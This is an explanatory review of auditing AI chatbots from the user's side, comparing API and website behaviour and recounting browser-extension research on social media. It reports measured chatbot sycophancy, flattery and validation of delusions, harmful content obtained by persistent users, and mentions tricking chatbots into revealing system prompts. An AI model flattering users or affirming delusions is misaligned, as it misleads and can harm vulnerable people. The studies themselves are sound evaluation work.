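# Auditing AI Chatbots from the User's Side: Browser Extensions, Donated Chats and Test Accounts

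## What can be observed from the user's side of a chatbot

An AI chatbot is a website or app in which people talk with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Copilot from Microsoft. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The vendors hold the records of users' conversations and publish little of them.

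In user-side auditing, outsiders measure a product in public use, either on the user's own device or through an ordinary account. These outsiders may be academics, journalists or users themselves, and the vendor need not cooperate or even know.

Most published testing of language models falls outside this definition because it uses the API (application programming interface), the paid channel through which developers send prompts to a model from their own software. The API and the chat interface, meaning the website or app, are different access surfaces, or routes by which a prompt reaches the system. Researchers often prefer the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is not what people using chatbots encounter, and Wang and colleagues measured consistently different scores on the two surfaces.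 Some features exist on only one surface. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of what chatbots remember about their users, had to automate the websites because the APIs offered no long-term memory.

A vendor's own auditors can presumably use a program to query its chatbot, while outside auditors and individual users may have to type their questions by hand, as Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) note in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. The vendor's auditors may also have access to logs, code and the model.

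Vendors' usage reports draw on those same internal records. Chatbots have no public counterpart to Google Trends, which shows what people search for. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) describe researchers relying on Reddit discussions instead. The most substantial analysis they found covers more than one million sampled ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI staff wrote much of it. No group of volunteers is likely to match a sample of that size, but the vendor decides what to count, and nobody outside can repeat the count.

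### The path of a message

When a user types a question into a chatbot in a browser, two computers share the work of answering it. The user's device, called the client, displays the page, collects what the user types and sends it to the server. The server, a machine that the vendor controls, does nearly everything else. "Client side" refers to whatever happens on the user's device, which is roughly all that an outsider can observe directly.

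**Typed text** is fully observable. The browser keeps a live, structured representation of the page, called the DOM (Document Object Model), which includes every text box, button and paragraph. Scripts running in the page can read it, including a prompt that the user has typed but not yet sent. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the web versions of 42 chatbots and found an analytics script on two of them reading the prompt directly from the input box. Researchers can collect prompts the same way with a browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser and that can read and change the pages they visit.

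When a user presses enter, the browser sends a request to the server, and even the address of that request carries some information. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used a commercial panel that logs which web addresses households request, but no prompts or replies. Opening a ChatGPT conversation calls an address that contains the conversation's identifier, and sending a message calls a different one. The address prefixes also differ between logged-in and anonymous users. Researchers can use these addresses to count conversations, but not to learn what they were about.

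**Account and routing** are the next step, which an outsider has to infer. The server looks up the subscription, the settings and perhaps an experimental group assigned by the vendor, and it may also pick a model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router that moves sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked but, according to the technology site The Decoder, did not otherwise notify the user. An auditor can therefore ask which model is active, but has to trust the answer and cannot see the rule behind the switch. Wang and colleagues spread their trials over several accounts to see whether the account mattered. They found no significant effect but could not rule out hidden experiments.

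**Stored memory** is partly visible to the user. According to *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), the server sends the model a context window containing the prompt, the vendor's instructions, the current chat and two kinds of memory. Saved memories are those the user has asked the chatbot to keep, and reference memories are those the system infers from past chats. In practice, ChatGPT also saves memories without an explicit request. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT records of 80 users and searched them for the messages that ChatGPT's memory tool leaves when it stores something. Of the 2,050 entries they found, 96% followed no explicit request from the user. A user's records can therefore show that ChatGPT stored her blood pressure, for example, but they are much weaker evidence of whether that memory affected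 a later answer about ibuprofen.

**The system prompt**, the hidden instructions that the vendor places before the user's message, does not appear on the page. Vendors sometimes announce changes to it. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt update in January 2026 that altered the default personality of the model then in use. To learn the wording, outsiders rely on copies that circulate online, which may be incomplete or out of date, or on tricking the chatbot into repeating its instructions. Harvey and colleagues suggest feeding an extracted prompt to the same underlying model through the API and auditing the resulting replica. They name Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, as a good candidate because its base model is publicly known. Such a replica reproduces only one layer of the product.

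**The model** itself is hidden from the user. The page may show a name, but the name does not identify the exact version of the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's output), the settings for randomness and reasoning effort, or how the servers divide the load. Wang and colleagues divide the path of a message into nine layers. They list the weights and the serving machinery as unobservable and call the uncertainty about weights a central limitation of their study. A chatbot and its provider's API can also openly offer different models. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged.

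**Web search and other tools** run on the server, yet they leave a detailed trace in the browser. While preparing *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) noticed that ChatGPT's web page held a hidden log of each search, with the queries ChatGPT had issued, the links it had retrieved and the links it had cited. They built a Chrome extension to save the log in September and October 2025, and saw that ChatGPT sends several batches of queries, opens only a small part of the results and cites even fewer. For the ibuprofen question, an auditor could compare the pages ChatGPT found with the ones it showed.

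The team reported the log to OpenAI as a possible vulnerability. OpenAI removed the most sensitive internal fields, including the output of a classifier that judged how much searching a question needed. It confirmed that it leaves the search data exposed on purpose because the page uses it to display the answer. Auditors can use this data, but OpenAI can remove it, and Guerra and colleagues could not work out from it which search engine supplied the results. Vendors also show some tool activity openly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* from autumn 2026 describe a model that splits a task among several agents and lets the user open completed tasks to see what each agent did.

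**Filters** may check the prompt before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. Çetin and colleagues count them among the points where vendors intervene, alongside training, system prompts and the selection of web sources. Safety measures can also take more than one message into account. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates for recognising risk that emerges over time. If the chatbot declines to discuss ibuprofen and recommends a pharmacist, the outsider sees the refusal but can only guess whether a filter, the system prompt or the model's training produced it, perhaps by varying the wording and watching when the refusal disappears.

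Users can observe both **the streamed reply and the finished page**. The reply arrives in pieces, so an automatic recorder can save it before it is complete. To avoid this, the *FORGETMENOT* software rereads Gemini's page up to five times until two successive readings match. The page then adds formatting, links and usually a title that summarises the conversation, all of which are in the DOM.

An outsider can therefore see clearly what the user sends and what the chatbot replies, but only some of what happens in between. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) similarly criticizes auditing in general for concentrating on models in isolation or on finished products as black boxes, and overlooking the components in between. As a result, a user-side auditor can establish that the answer to the ibuprofen question changed between March and April, but usually not whether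 a new model, a rewritten system prompt or a different filter changed it. The cause is particularly hard to establish after a silent update, one that the vendor does not announce.

### Five audit designs, and what became of them

The methods for observing chatbots grew out of earlier work on search engines and social media. The main reference is *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, who borrowed the idea of an audit from social science. US government economists had developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, and later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names and compared the responses. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way and described five designs.

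In a **code audit**, researchers obtain the algorithm itself, either because the company publishes it or because a trusted third party holds a copy for experts. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would work because companies guard their code as a trade secret, publishing it would help spammers, and researchers cannot tell from reading a complicated program what it will do with real data. The last objection is stronger for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one can read like a program. From the user's side, researchers can obtain only parts of the system, namely extracted system prompts and the scripts that the chat page sends to the browser. Bekos and colleagues studied those scripts by running chatbot sites in a modified browser that logs each operation a script performs.

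A **noninvasive user audit** collects information about people's normal use without disturbing the platform, either by surveying them or by having them share their queries and results. The method is limited because memory is unreliable, a representative sample is expensive, and it is hard to tell what caused a difference between users without random assignment. Sandvig and colleagues suggested that saved pages and browser plug-ins could replace memory, and two of the main chatbot methods do this.

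Browser extensions record conversations as they happen. *SearchLog* (2026), an extension for laboratory studies of web search, saves a timed record of events and copies of the page, and its developers plan to cover ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude by reading the DOM in the same way. Data donation, in which users knowingly give researchers a copy of their own records from a service, covers past conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated 138,000 conversations, the oldest from December 2022. Each message in an exported history includes its text, some metadata and a label for the sender, which is user, assistant or tool according to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026). Sampling remains a problem, because the participants in that health study were paid crowdworkers willing to share their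 chats, and people with the most to hide presumably do not take part.

In a **scraping audit**, a researcher's script sends a platform repeated queries without pretending to be a typical user. The 2014 example is a journalist at *The Atlantic* who requested Netflix web addresses one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Testing language models through an API is also a scraping audit, as is using a script to ask a chat interface thousands of benchmark questions through blank accounts, as Wang and colleagues did.

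In a **sock puppet audit**, programs impersonate users with chosen characteristics. The researcher controls how these users differ and can examine sensitive matters, such as HIV status or poverty, without exposing anyone. The chatbot version is the scripted test account. Sandvig and colleagues expected legal trouble to rule the design out in many important cases, but researchers have used it more than that forecast suggested. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes sock puppets as the focus of more recent auditing work and uses language models to play them.

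Sandvig and colleagues put most hope in the **crowdsourced audit**, which replaces the programs with people who carry out the researcher's instructions. For chatbots, real users enter set prompts in their own accounts, with whatever memory those accounts hold. Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo showed in 2025 that identical prompts could draw different responses from the bare model and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the products personalise. An extension can serve the same purpose, since it can change what a volunteer sees as well as record it. If the researcher assigns the changes at random, the user audit becomes an experiment and loses its main weakness.

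Traffic inspection does not fit clearly among the five. The researcher uses a chatbot while recording everything the browser sends, to learn which other companies receive the conversation rather than to judge the replies. Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbots this way with new accounts and a single question, "pregnancy test near me". They also saw some sites route analytics data through the vendor's own address, from which it may be passed on without the browser recording it.

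### Four methods compared

The methods differ mainly in whether they capture real conversations or controlled ones. Each also misses some information. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a week-long extension study, had to ask participants to use ChatGPT only in Chrome, because the extension would have missed any use elsewhere. Donated histories omit some details by design. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, a script on the participant's device removed names and contact details before upload.

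| Method | Whose conversations are seen | Who chooses the prompts | What the method cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Volunteers', from installation onwards | The volunteers, unless the researcher assigns prompts | Phone apps and other browsers; the system prompt, filters and model on the server |
| Donated history | Those of users who agree to share their records, sometimes going back years | The users, mostly before they heard of the study | The page as it looked on screen; hidden instructions and filters; details removed before upload |
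| Scripted test account | Only the researchers' own | The researchers | What real people ask; how the product treats an account with years of genuine use |
| Traffic inspection | Usually the researchers' own test sessions | The researchers | What the vendor's servers pass on to others; how the reply came about |

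## Why tests through the API do not settle how the product behaves

Testing a chatbot through its website is slow and would have little point if the API gave the same results. Most researchers have worked as if it did. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In 96% of those studies, researchers tested the models mainly through APIs, and Klem and Peters found only one that directly compared the API with the chat interface.

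In 2026 several teams published results from sending the same prompts through both the API and the product. The answers often differ enough to matter, but the direction of the difference depends on the vendor, the behaviour and sometimes the month of testing.

### Nine benchmarks on seven systems

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Between March and May 2026 they tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and the Fast and Thinking modes of Gemini 3 Flash. They paired each with the API model that matched it most closely by name and documentation, and ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on both. Six of the benchmarks measure general ability. These originally contain 28,659 questions, too many to submit repeatedly through a website, so the team used a published selection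 of the 858 most informative. The other three benchmarks cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy.

The team spent much of its effort ruling out other reasons for a difference between the two routes. For each question, the software waited until every session was ready and then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so a vendor was unlikely to release an update between submissions. The team switched off memory, chat history and tools such as web search. Gemini had no setting to turn off web search, so they asked it not to search, on both routes. They ran every question five times, with a fresh browser profile for each run, and scored all replies as plain text with the same software. One author checked 1,280 scored answers by hand, mostly ones the software had marked wrong, and agreed with the software on 98.7%.

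The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Each system scored lower on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The table gives the average scores for each benchmark. Its last column shows how closely the systems' ranking through the API matched their ranking on the website, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

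| Benchmark | What a good score requires | API | Chat interface | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answering science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Solving school mathematics problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Picking the likeliest continuation of a scene | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Answering questions from 57 academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
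| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | Choosing which of two words fills a blank | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Answering without relying on stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowing expert-level facts | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Not siding with both parties to a quarrel | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

The largest average gap is on AITA, the sycophancy test. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each item pairs a post whose author the forum judged not to be in the wrong with a version of the same quarrel told by the other party. A chatbot that sides with both narrators is agreeing with whoever is speaking. AITA contributes a good deal to the overall result, and the average gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points.

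AITA also produced the largest gap in the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 cleared both narrators in 27% of pairs through the API and in 56% on the website. A researcher with only the API results would have underestimated the website's rate by about half.

GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% on WinoGrande through the API but only 75% on the website, where guessing would yield about 50%. Its answers were also less consistent on the website. Test–retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same prompt get the same score, was 96% through the API and 78% on the website. Across the whole study, the difference in agreement was much smaller, 96.9% against 94.8%, and it was largest for the two ChatGPT systems.

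Of 63 comparisons (seven systems on nine benchmarks), 42 showed a statistically significant gap between the API and the website after correction for the number of tests. The API did better in 40 of the 42. The two exceptions were both for GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored about 3 points higher on the website on HellaSwag and 2.5 points higher on BBQ. The other 21 comparisons showed no reliable difference, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same score on both routes on ARC and TruthfulQA. An API result is therefore sometimes a good guide to the website, but nobody can tell when without testing both.

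The average rank correlation of 0.52 understates the agreement between the API and the website. On MMLU, all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, so small random changes could have reordered them even if the test had been repeated through the same route. On AA-Omniscience, scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the order hardly changed. Large differences between systems therefore tend to carry over to the website, but narrow leads may not. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by five points on WinoGrande through the API but scored slightly lower than Haiku on the website.

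Wang and colleagues also write that switching from the API to the website can hurt performance as much as downgrading by a full model version. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost about five points on the website, while GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. The two gaps are similar in size, but "downgrading" is an odd word here because the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

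### Trying to rebuild the website from API settings

The gap would matter less if researchers could close it by changing the API's settings. Wang and colleagues tried adding system prompts that circulate online to their API requests, which they could do for five of the seven systems. This narrowed the average gap by only a tenth of a point, and 22 of 45 comparisons still differed significantly. The prompts did make the API's answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the website's. Hidden instructions may therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but the circulating versions do not explain the lower scores.

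In several cases the added prompt made the imitation worse. GPT 5.3 Instant had scored 88% on HellaSwag through the API and 91% on the website, but with the prompt it fell to 63%. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79% to 88%, although the website scored 68%. Gemini 3 Flash Fast overshot the website's 67%, dropping from 86% to 56%. The real prompts might work better than the circulating copies. Even so, anyone who audits a replica built from an extracted prompt, as Harvey and colleagues suggest, should first compare it with the real product.

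The team also varied the API settings that control how randomly a model picks its words and how long it reasons before answering. Changing the randomness settings did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the reasoning effort significantly affected it in only one of eight. However, the team ran these tests only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were modest, not on the two benchmarks with the largest gaps.

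On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off scored 85% through the API, still ten points above GPT 5.4 Thinking on the website. This suggests that even if the website lets the model think less, that would explain less than half of the drop in score.

### Which route is more sycophantic?

Klem and Peters ran a much larger test with the same kind of Reddit posts and collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They counted how often each chatbot sided with both parties to a quarrel. They also had a language model judge whether the replies validated the poster's feelings or behaviour, softened criticism that was due, or accepted the poster's account without question.

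The chat interfaces were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, with the odds of a sycophantic reply up to 7.6 times as high. DeepSeek was an exception. It sided with both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API and in 43% on the website. Wang and colleagues had also found more sycophancy on the website for six of their seven systems. Both studies took their posts from the same collection, so the result may not extend to other kinds of conversation.

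*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports a gap in the opposite direction for ChatGPT-4o. A language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed early signs of mania or wanted to discuss a half-formed theory. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, one for every combination of 14 opening messages, two models (ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5) and two routes (the API and the website). For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants graded each of ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

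ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of harmful behaviour per turn through the API and 7.4 on the website, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as much. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse on the website, scoring 2.3 for harmful behaviour against 2.0 through the API, and 3.2 for protective behaviour against 5.1. This reversal is tentative, because the difference in harmful behaviour is smaller than the standard error of either score and each figure comes from only 14 conversations. The gap for ChatGPT-4o is much larger. The overall pattern was the same with every human or automated grader, although the two assistants who graded turns agreed only moderately on individual ones.

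These gaps also distort the comparison between the two models. ChatGPT-4o's harmful score was more than six times that of ChatGPT-5 through the API, but about three times on the website. A study confined to the API would have correctly found ChatGPT-5 safer but made the improvement look about twice as large.

Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the experiment, then compared their API results from October 2025 with a test of the same API models two months earlier, using the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, while ChatGPT-4o had barely changed. The API model was named gpt-5-chat-latest throughout. According to OpenAI's documentation, that name points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI can therefore change the model without changing the name, and an API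 result obtained under such a name can go out of date as quickly as a result from the website.

### Refusals and cited sources

A vendor might reasonably filter more strictly on a website that anyone can use than in a product for developers. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested for this in October 2025 by sending 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their APIs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the moderation rate was 18% for both websites, 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. A classifier that the team had trained earlier gave much higher rates, 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs, but it also showed more moderation on the websites.

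Because the two counting methods disagree so much, the direction of the difference is more credible than either set of percentages. Even the direction is uncertain for ChatGPT, since GPT-4o's figures differ by only five statements in a hundred. Human and automated judges agreed only slightly better than chance about which reply was more moderated. The team also put its standard instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message for the website, and this difference could have changed some answers.

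Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found a clearer case of a refusal that API testing would have missed. They asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific reliability of a passage that presents ethnic nationalism as a conclusion of evolutionary biology. On the website, Claude Opus 4.1 declined in all 15 attempts, saying that a score would lend the passage scientific credibility, but through the API the same model answered 25 every time.

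Their results for Grok, xAI's chatbot, show that such gaps can appear without warning. At the end of October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they had settled at around 71, although xAI had announced no new version. The average rating through the API was 24.8 both times, so a researcher monitoring Grok only through the API would have missed the change.

In late November the newer Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API and 72 on the website. By February 2026 the API average was still 75, but the answer on the website was 0 in 13 of 15 attempts. A check that the two routes agree can therefore go out of date, in this case in less than three months.

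The direction of the gap varied here too. GPT-4.1 rated the passage 22 points higher through the API than on the website, Gemini 3 Pro rated it 21 points lower, and GPT-5.2 gave almost the same rating on both. These results come from a single passage. The team set the API's randomness to zero but could not do the same on the websites, which probably explains some of the wider spread of ratings there.

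The website and the API can also both search the web. Wang and colleagues had prevented this as far as they could, but Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) left search available in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini 117 shopping questions written by real users, repeating each question three times per chatbot. As soon as the website had answered, their software sent the same question to the API, producing 702 pairs of answers.

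The average overlap between the sites cited in each pair of answers was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, calculated as the number of sites the two answers shared divided by the number of distinct sites cited across both. In 61% of the ChatGPT pairs, the two answers had no site in common.

A chatbot asked the same question twice on its website also cites different sites, so these figures should not be judged against 100%. The sites cited in two answers from the ChatGPT website overlapped by 26.0% on average, and those from the Gemini website by 29.8%. The overlap between an API answer and a website answer was roughly half as large.

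Answers from the API and the website also tend to cite different kinds of site, which chance variation between answers would not explain. Gemini was 44 percentage points more likely to cite YouTube through the API than on the website, and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. ChatGPT cited manufacturers' pages more often through the API and technology magazines more often on the website. An auditor using the API to test whether ChatGPT relies too much on manufacturers would therefore not be measuring what shoppers see.

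### Whether both routes lead to the same model

The main objection to all these comparisons is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the website and the API run the same model. If they run different models, the gap in behavior may come from the models rather than from the instructions, filters and other software around them.

In one audit, the ChatGPT app and the API test used different models. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, a brief from McGill University, tested whether persistent users could obtain harmful content from four chatbots, in six categories of harm taken from a Canadian bill. ChatGPT produced such content in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the consumer app. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues therefore could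 not separate the effect of OpenAI's additional safeguards in the app from the effect of the model. Gemini's rates were 62% through the API and 67% in the app, a difference of about three attempts in 60.

In the other studies, it is uncertain whether the model tested through the API matches the one in the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, so they could not see the model's name. They asked the chatbot and got the answer gpt-5.6-luna, which they could not verify. Wang and colleagues could match the models only by their published names.

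*LLM Spirals of Delusion* accessed OpenAI's API through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors. Scarso and colleagues had stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the vendors' own APIs by up to ten points on their scale. Some of the gap for ChatGPT-4o may therefore have come from OpenRouter.

There is evidence that the surrounding software could produce gaps of this size on its own. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to the same API model, some scores moved by 25 or 30 points. This shows that hidden instructions can have a large effect, but not that they caused the gaps on the real websites. Grok's sudden change in November 2025 may also have come from new instructions. Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts around that time, but xAI published nothing to confirm it.

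The automated browsers that some teams used cannot fully explain the gaps between API and product results. Gaps also appeared in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* and in the studies by Scarso and colleagues and Lipphardt and colleagues, where people entered the prompts by hand. Automation may still contribute. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so their software entered the text without pasting it.

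The objection does rule out claims about causes. These studies cannot show that a chat interface makes a model less accurate, or that an app's filters stop a certain share of harmful answers. But the narrower claim, that an API score may not describe the website, still holds. If a vendor runs a smaller model on its website than in its API, that is one more reason the score may not apply. Steel and colleagues similarly argue that regulation should apply to the product as deployed, including the vendor's choice of model. Researchers also cannot correct API scores by a fixed amount, because the gap varies in size and direction.

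Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh argued in 2025 that auditors neglect a "missing middle" of layers between the model and the finished product. The failed attempt to imitate the websites through the API supports this view, since the API offers only the controls the vendor chooses to expose.

To find the cause of a gap between the API and the chat product, researchers would need to change one layer at a time, or at least learn which model answered. Kirgis and colleagues ask vendors for an API that reproduces the chat product as closely as possible. They note that researchers currently cannot test OpenAI's router for sensitive conversations at scale.

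### When the API is the better tool

API tests are still better for questions about the model itself. Only the API allowed Wang and colleagues to add a system prompt while keeping everything else constant. Some API models also have a date in their name, as the GPT 5.4 model in that study did, so researchers can return to a particular version rather than use the current one.

The API is also the right place to study the many other products companies build on it. A shop's customer-service chatbot may run on Claude without any of the software behind Claude's own website. The McGill team obtained harmful content from Claude Haiku's API in 2% of 60 attempts. That result is more relevant to such a shop than any result from the website, although the shop's own instructions could still change how its chatbot behaves.

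Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the vendors. At that rate, one pass through the original 28,659 questions would take about 24 days.

The API also sometimes provides more information than the website does about how an answer was produced. In the shopping study, OpenAI's API listed every page a search returned, an average of 37 per question, of which about three were cited. Researchers can learn a lot from that list about what ChatGPT's search tends to discard, as long as they don't assume that the website searched the same pages.

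A practical compromise is to test widely through the API and soon afterwards check the important findings on the website. This check matters most for sycophancy, refusals and cited sources, where the studies found some of the largest gaps between the two. It matters less for the science questions in ARC, where average scores differed by less than half a point.

Even tests on the website can miss what regular users see, because most of those described here used new accounts or temporary chats, without the memory that builds up over months. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, instead asked 15 volunteers to have their own chatbots fill in psychological questionnaires, and found correlations between the volunteers' answers and the chatbots'. Fifteen people are too few to settle how much a chatbot adapts to its user. If it does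 adapt, tests through the API or a new account won't show it, and researchers will need to see conversations from people's own accounts.

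## Browser extensions that record real conversations

Browser extensions can collect chatbot conversations from people's own accounts during normal use. Researchers developed the method on social media, where it produced findings that nobody could have obtained from the companies' own data. It also led to public disputes between Facebook and two research groups.

### Precedents on social media

The longest-running project began at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. In September 2017 its journalists released an extension that collected advertisements from volunteers' Facebook feeds and put the political ones in a public database. Until then, people could see a political advertisement only if Facebook showed it to them. Julia Angwin, who led the work, recalls in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) that the extension found political advertisements that nobody could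 trace to a source and others that were scams or contained malware. In 2019 Facebook blocked the extension from collecting information about whom advertisers were targeting.

Researchers at New York University took the project over and released a new extension, Ad Observer, in 2020. About 16,000 people had installed it by August 2021. The team used its data and other sources to estimate how well Facebook recognised political advertisements that the advertiser had not declared. Facebook's public ad library could not show this on its own, because it omits the advertisements Facebook fails to recognise. Facebook caught about 90%, according to the lead researcher, Laura Edelson, but the rest amounted to hundreds of thousands of advertisements missing from the library.

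Facebook told the team in the summer of 2020 that the extension would break its terms of service, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) explained the company's decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about users who had neither installed it nor consented. He also linked the decision to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC rejected that link within days, and Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

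The evidence on consent also favours the researchers. In *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says it reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. It found that Ad Observer collected advertisements and their targeting data, but no personal posts or information about friends. Edelson believed that Facebook was counting advertisers' names and pages as private user data, although only public pages can advertise.

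Most of the data on the project's website, Ad Observatory, came from Facebook's ad library, which the researchers could reach only through their personal accounts. When they lost those accounts, the website and a separate monitoring tool for civil society groups shut down, although Facebook did nothing to the extension itself. The website later returned, and Cybersecurity for Democracy still asks visitors to its *Ad Observatory* page to install Ad Observer.

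AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, had already given up a similar project. In 2020 it released a browser add-on that opened Instagram at regular intervals and noted which posts appeared at the top of the feed. For the first study, 26 volunteers followed a selection of 37 professional content creators. Posts showing women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, made up 21% of what the creators published but 30% of what appeared in the volunteers' feeds. Kayser-Bril reports in *Undress or fail* that showing a woman in a bikini or underwear made a post 54% more likely to appear, while showing a bare-chested man made it 28% more likely.

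Facebook replied that Instagram ranks posts by users' interests and called the research flawed. The study shows what Instagram placed first for these volunteers, but it cannot show whether the ranking favoured pictures of bare skin directly or because they attract likes.

About 1,500 people installed the add-on, and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used their data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke the company's ban on automated data collection. Facebook also alleged that the add-on breached European data protection law by collecting pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted those pictures on arrival. It still ended the project that July because it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of Facebook's size.

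The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, paid participants to run Citizen Browser, a separate application that logged in to their Facebook accounts. According to The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser*, it collected data a few times a day, whether or not the panelist was on Facebook. The panel stayed at around 1,000 people, with new recruits replacing those who left. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports more than 3,500 sign-ups in total.

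The Markup (2021) found from the panel's feeds that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising Congress it would stop. In January 2021 The Markup also found that very few news stories about the Capitol riot had reached both Trump voters and Biden voters on the panel.

Mozilla's RegretsReporter left more of the selection to volunteers, who flagged YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla reported in 2021 that YouTube had recommended most of the flagged videos. Because volunteers flagged only videos that bothered them, the sample may differ from what YouTube usually recommends.

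Citizen Browser and the Instagram add-on could open a feed without the user, because Facebook and Instagram fill the feed with other people's posts. But a chatbot's page stays nearly empty until the user types something. An extension that studies real chatbot use therefore has to record the volunteers' own words, which are often much more private than the advertisements they see.

### From installation to upload

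Every extension contains a manifest, a file that lists the sites where it may run and the browser functions it needs. The browser shows the user these permissions at installation. Mozilla's add-on page for Ad Observer, for example, lists only facebook.com and YouTube. An extension for studying only ChatGPT could request access to that one site, but one for studying general browsing needs access to every page.

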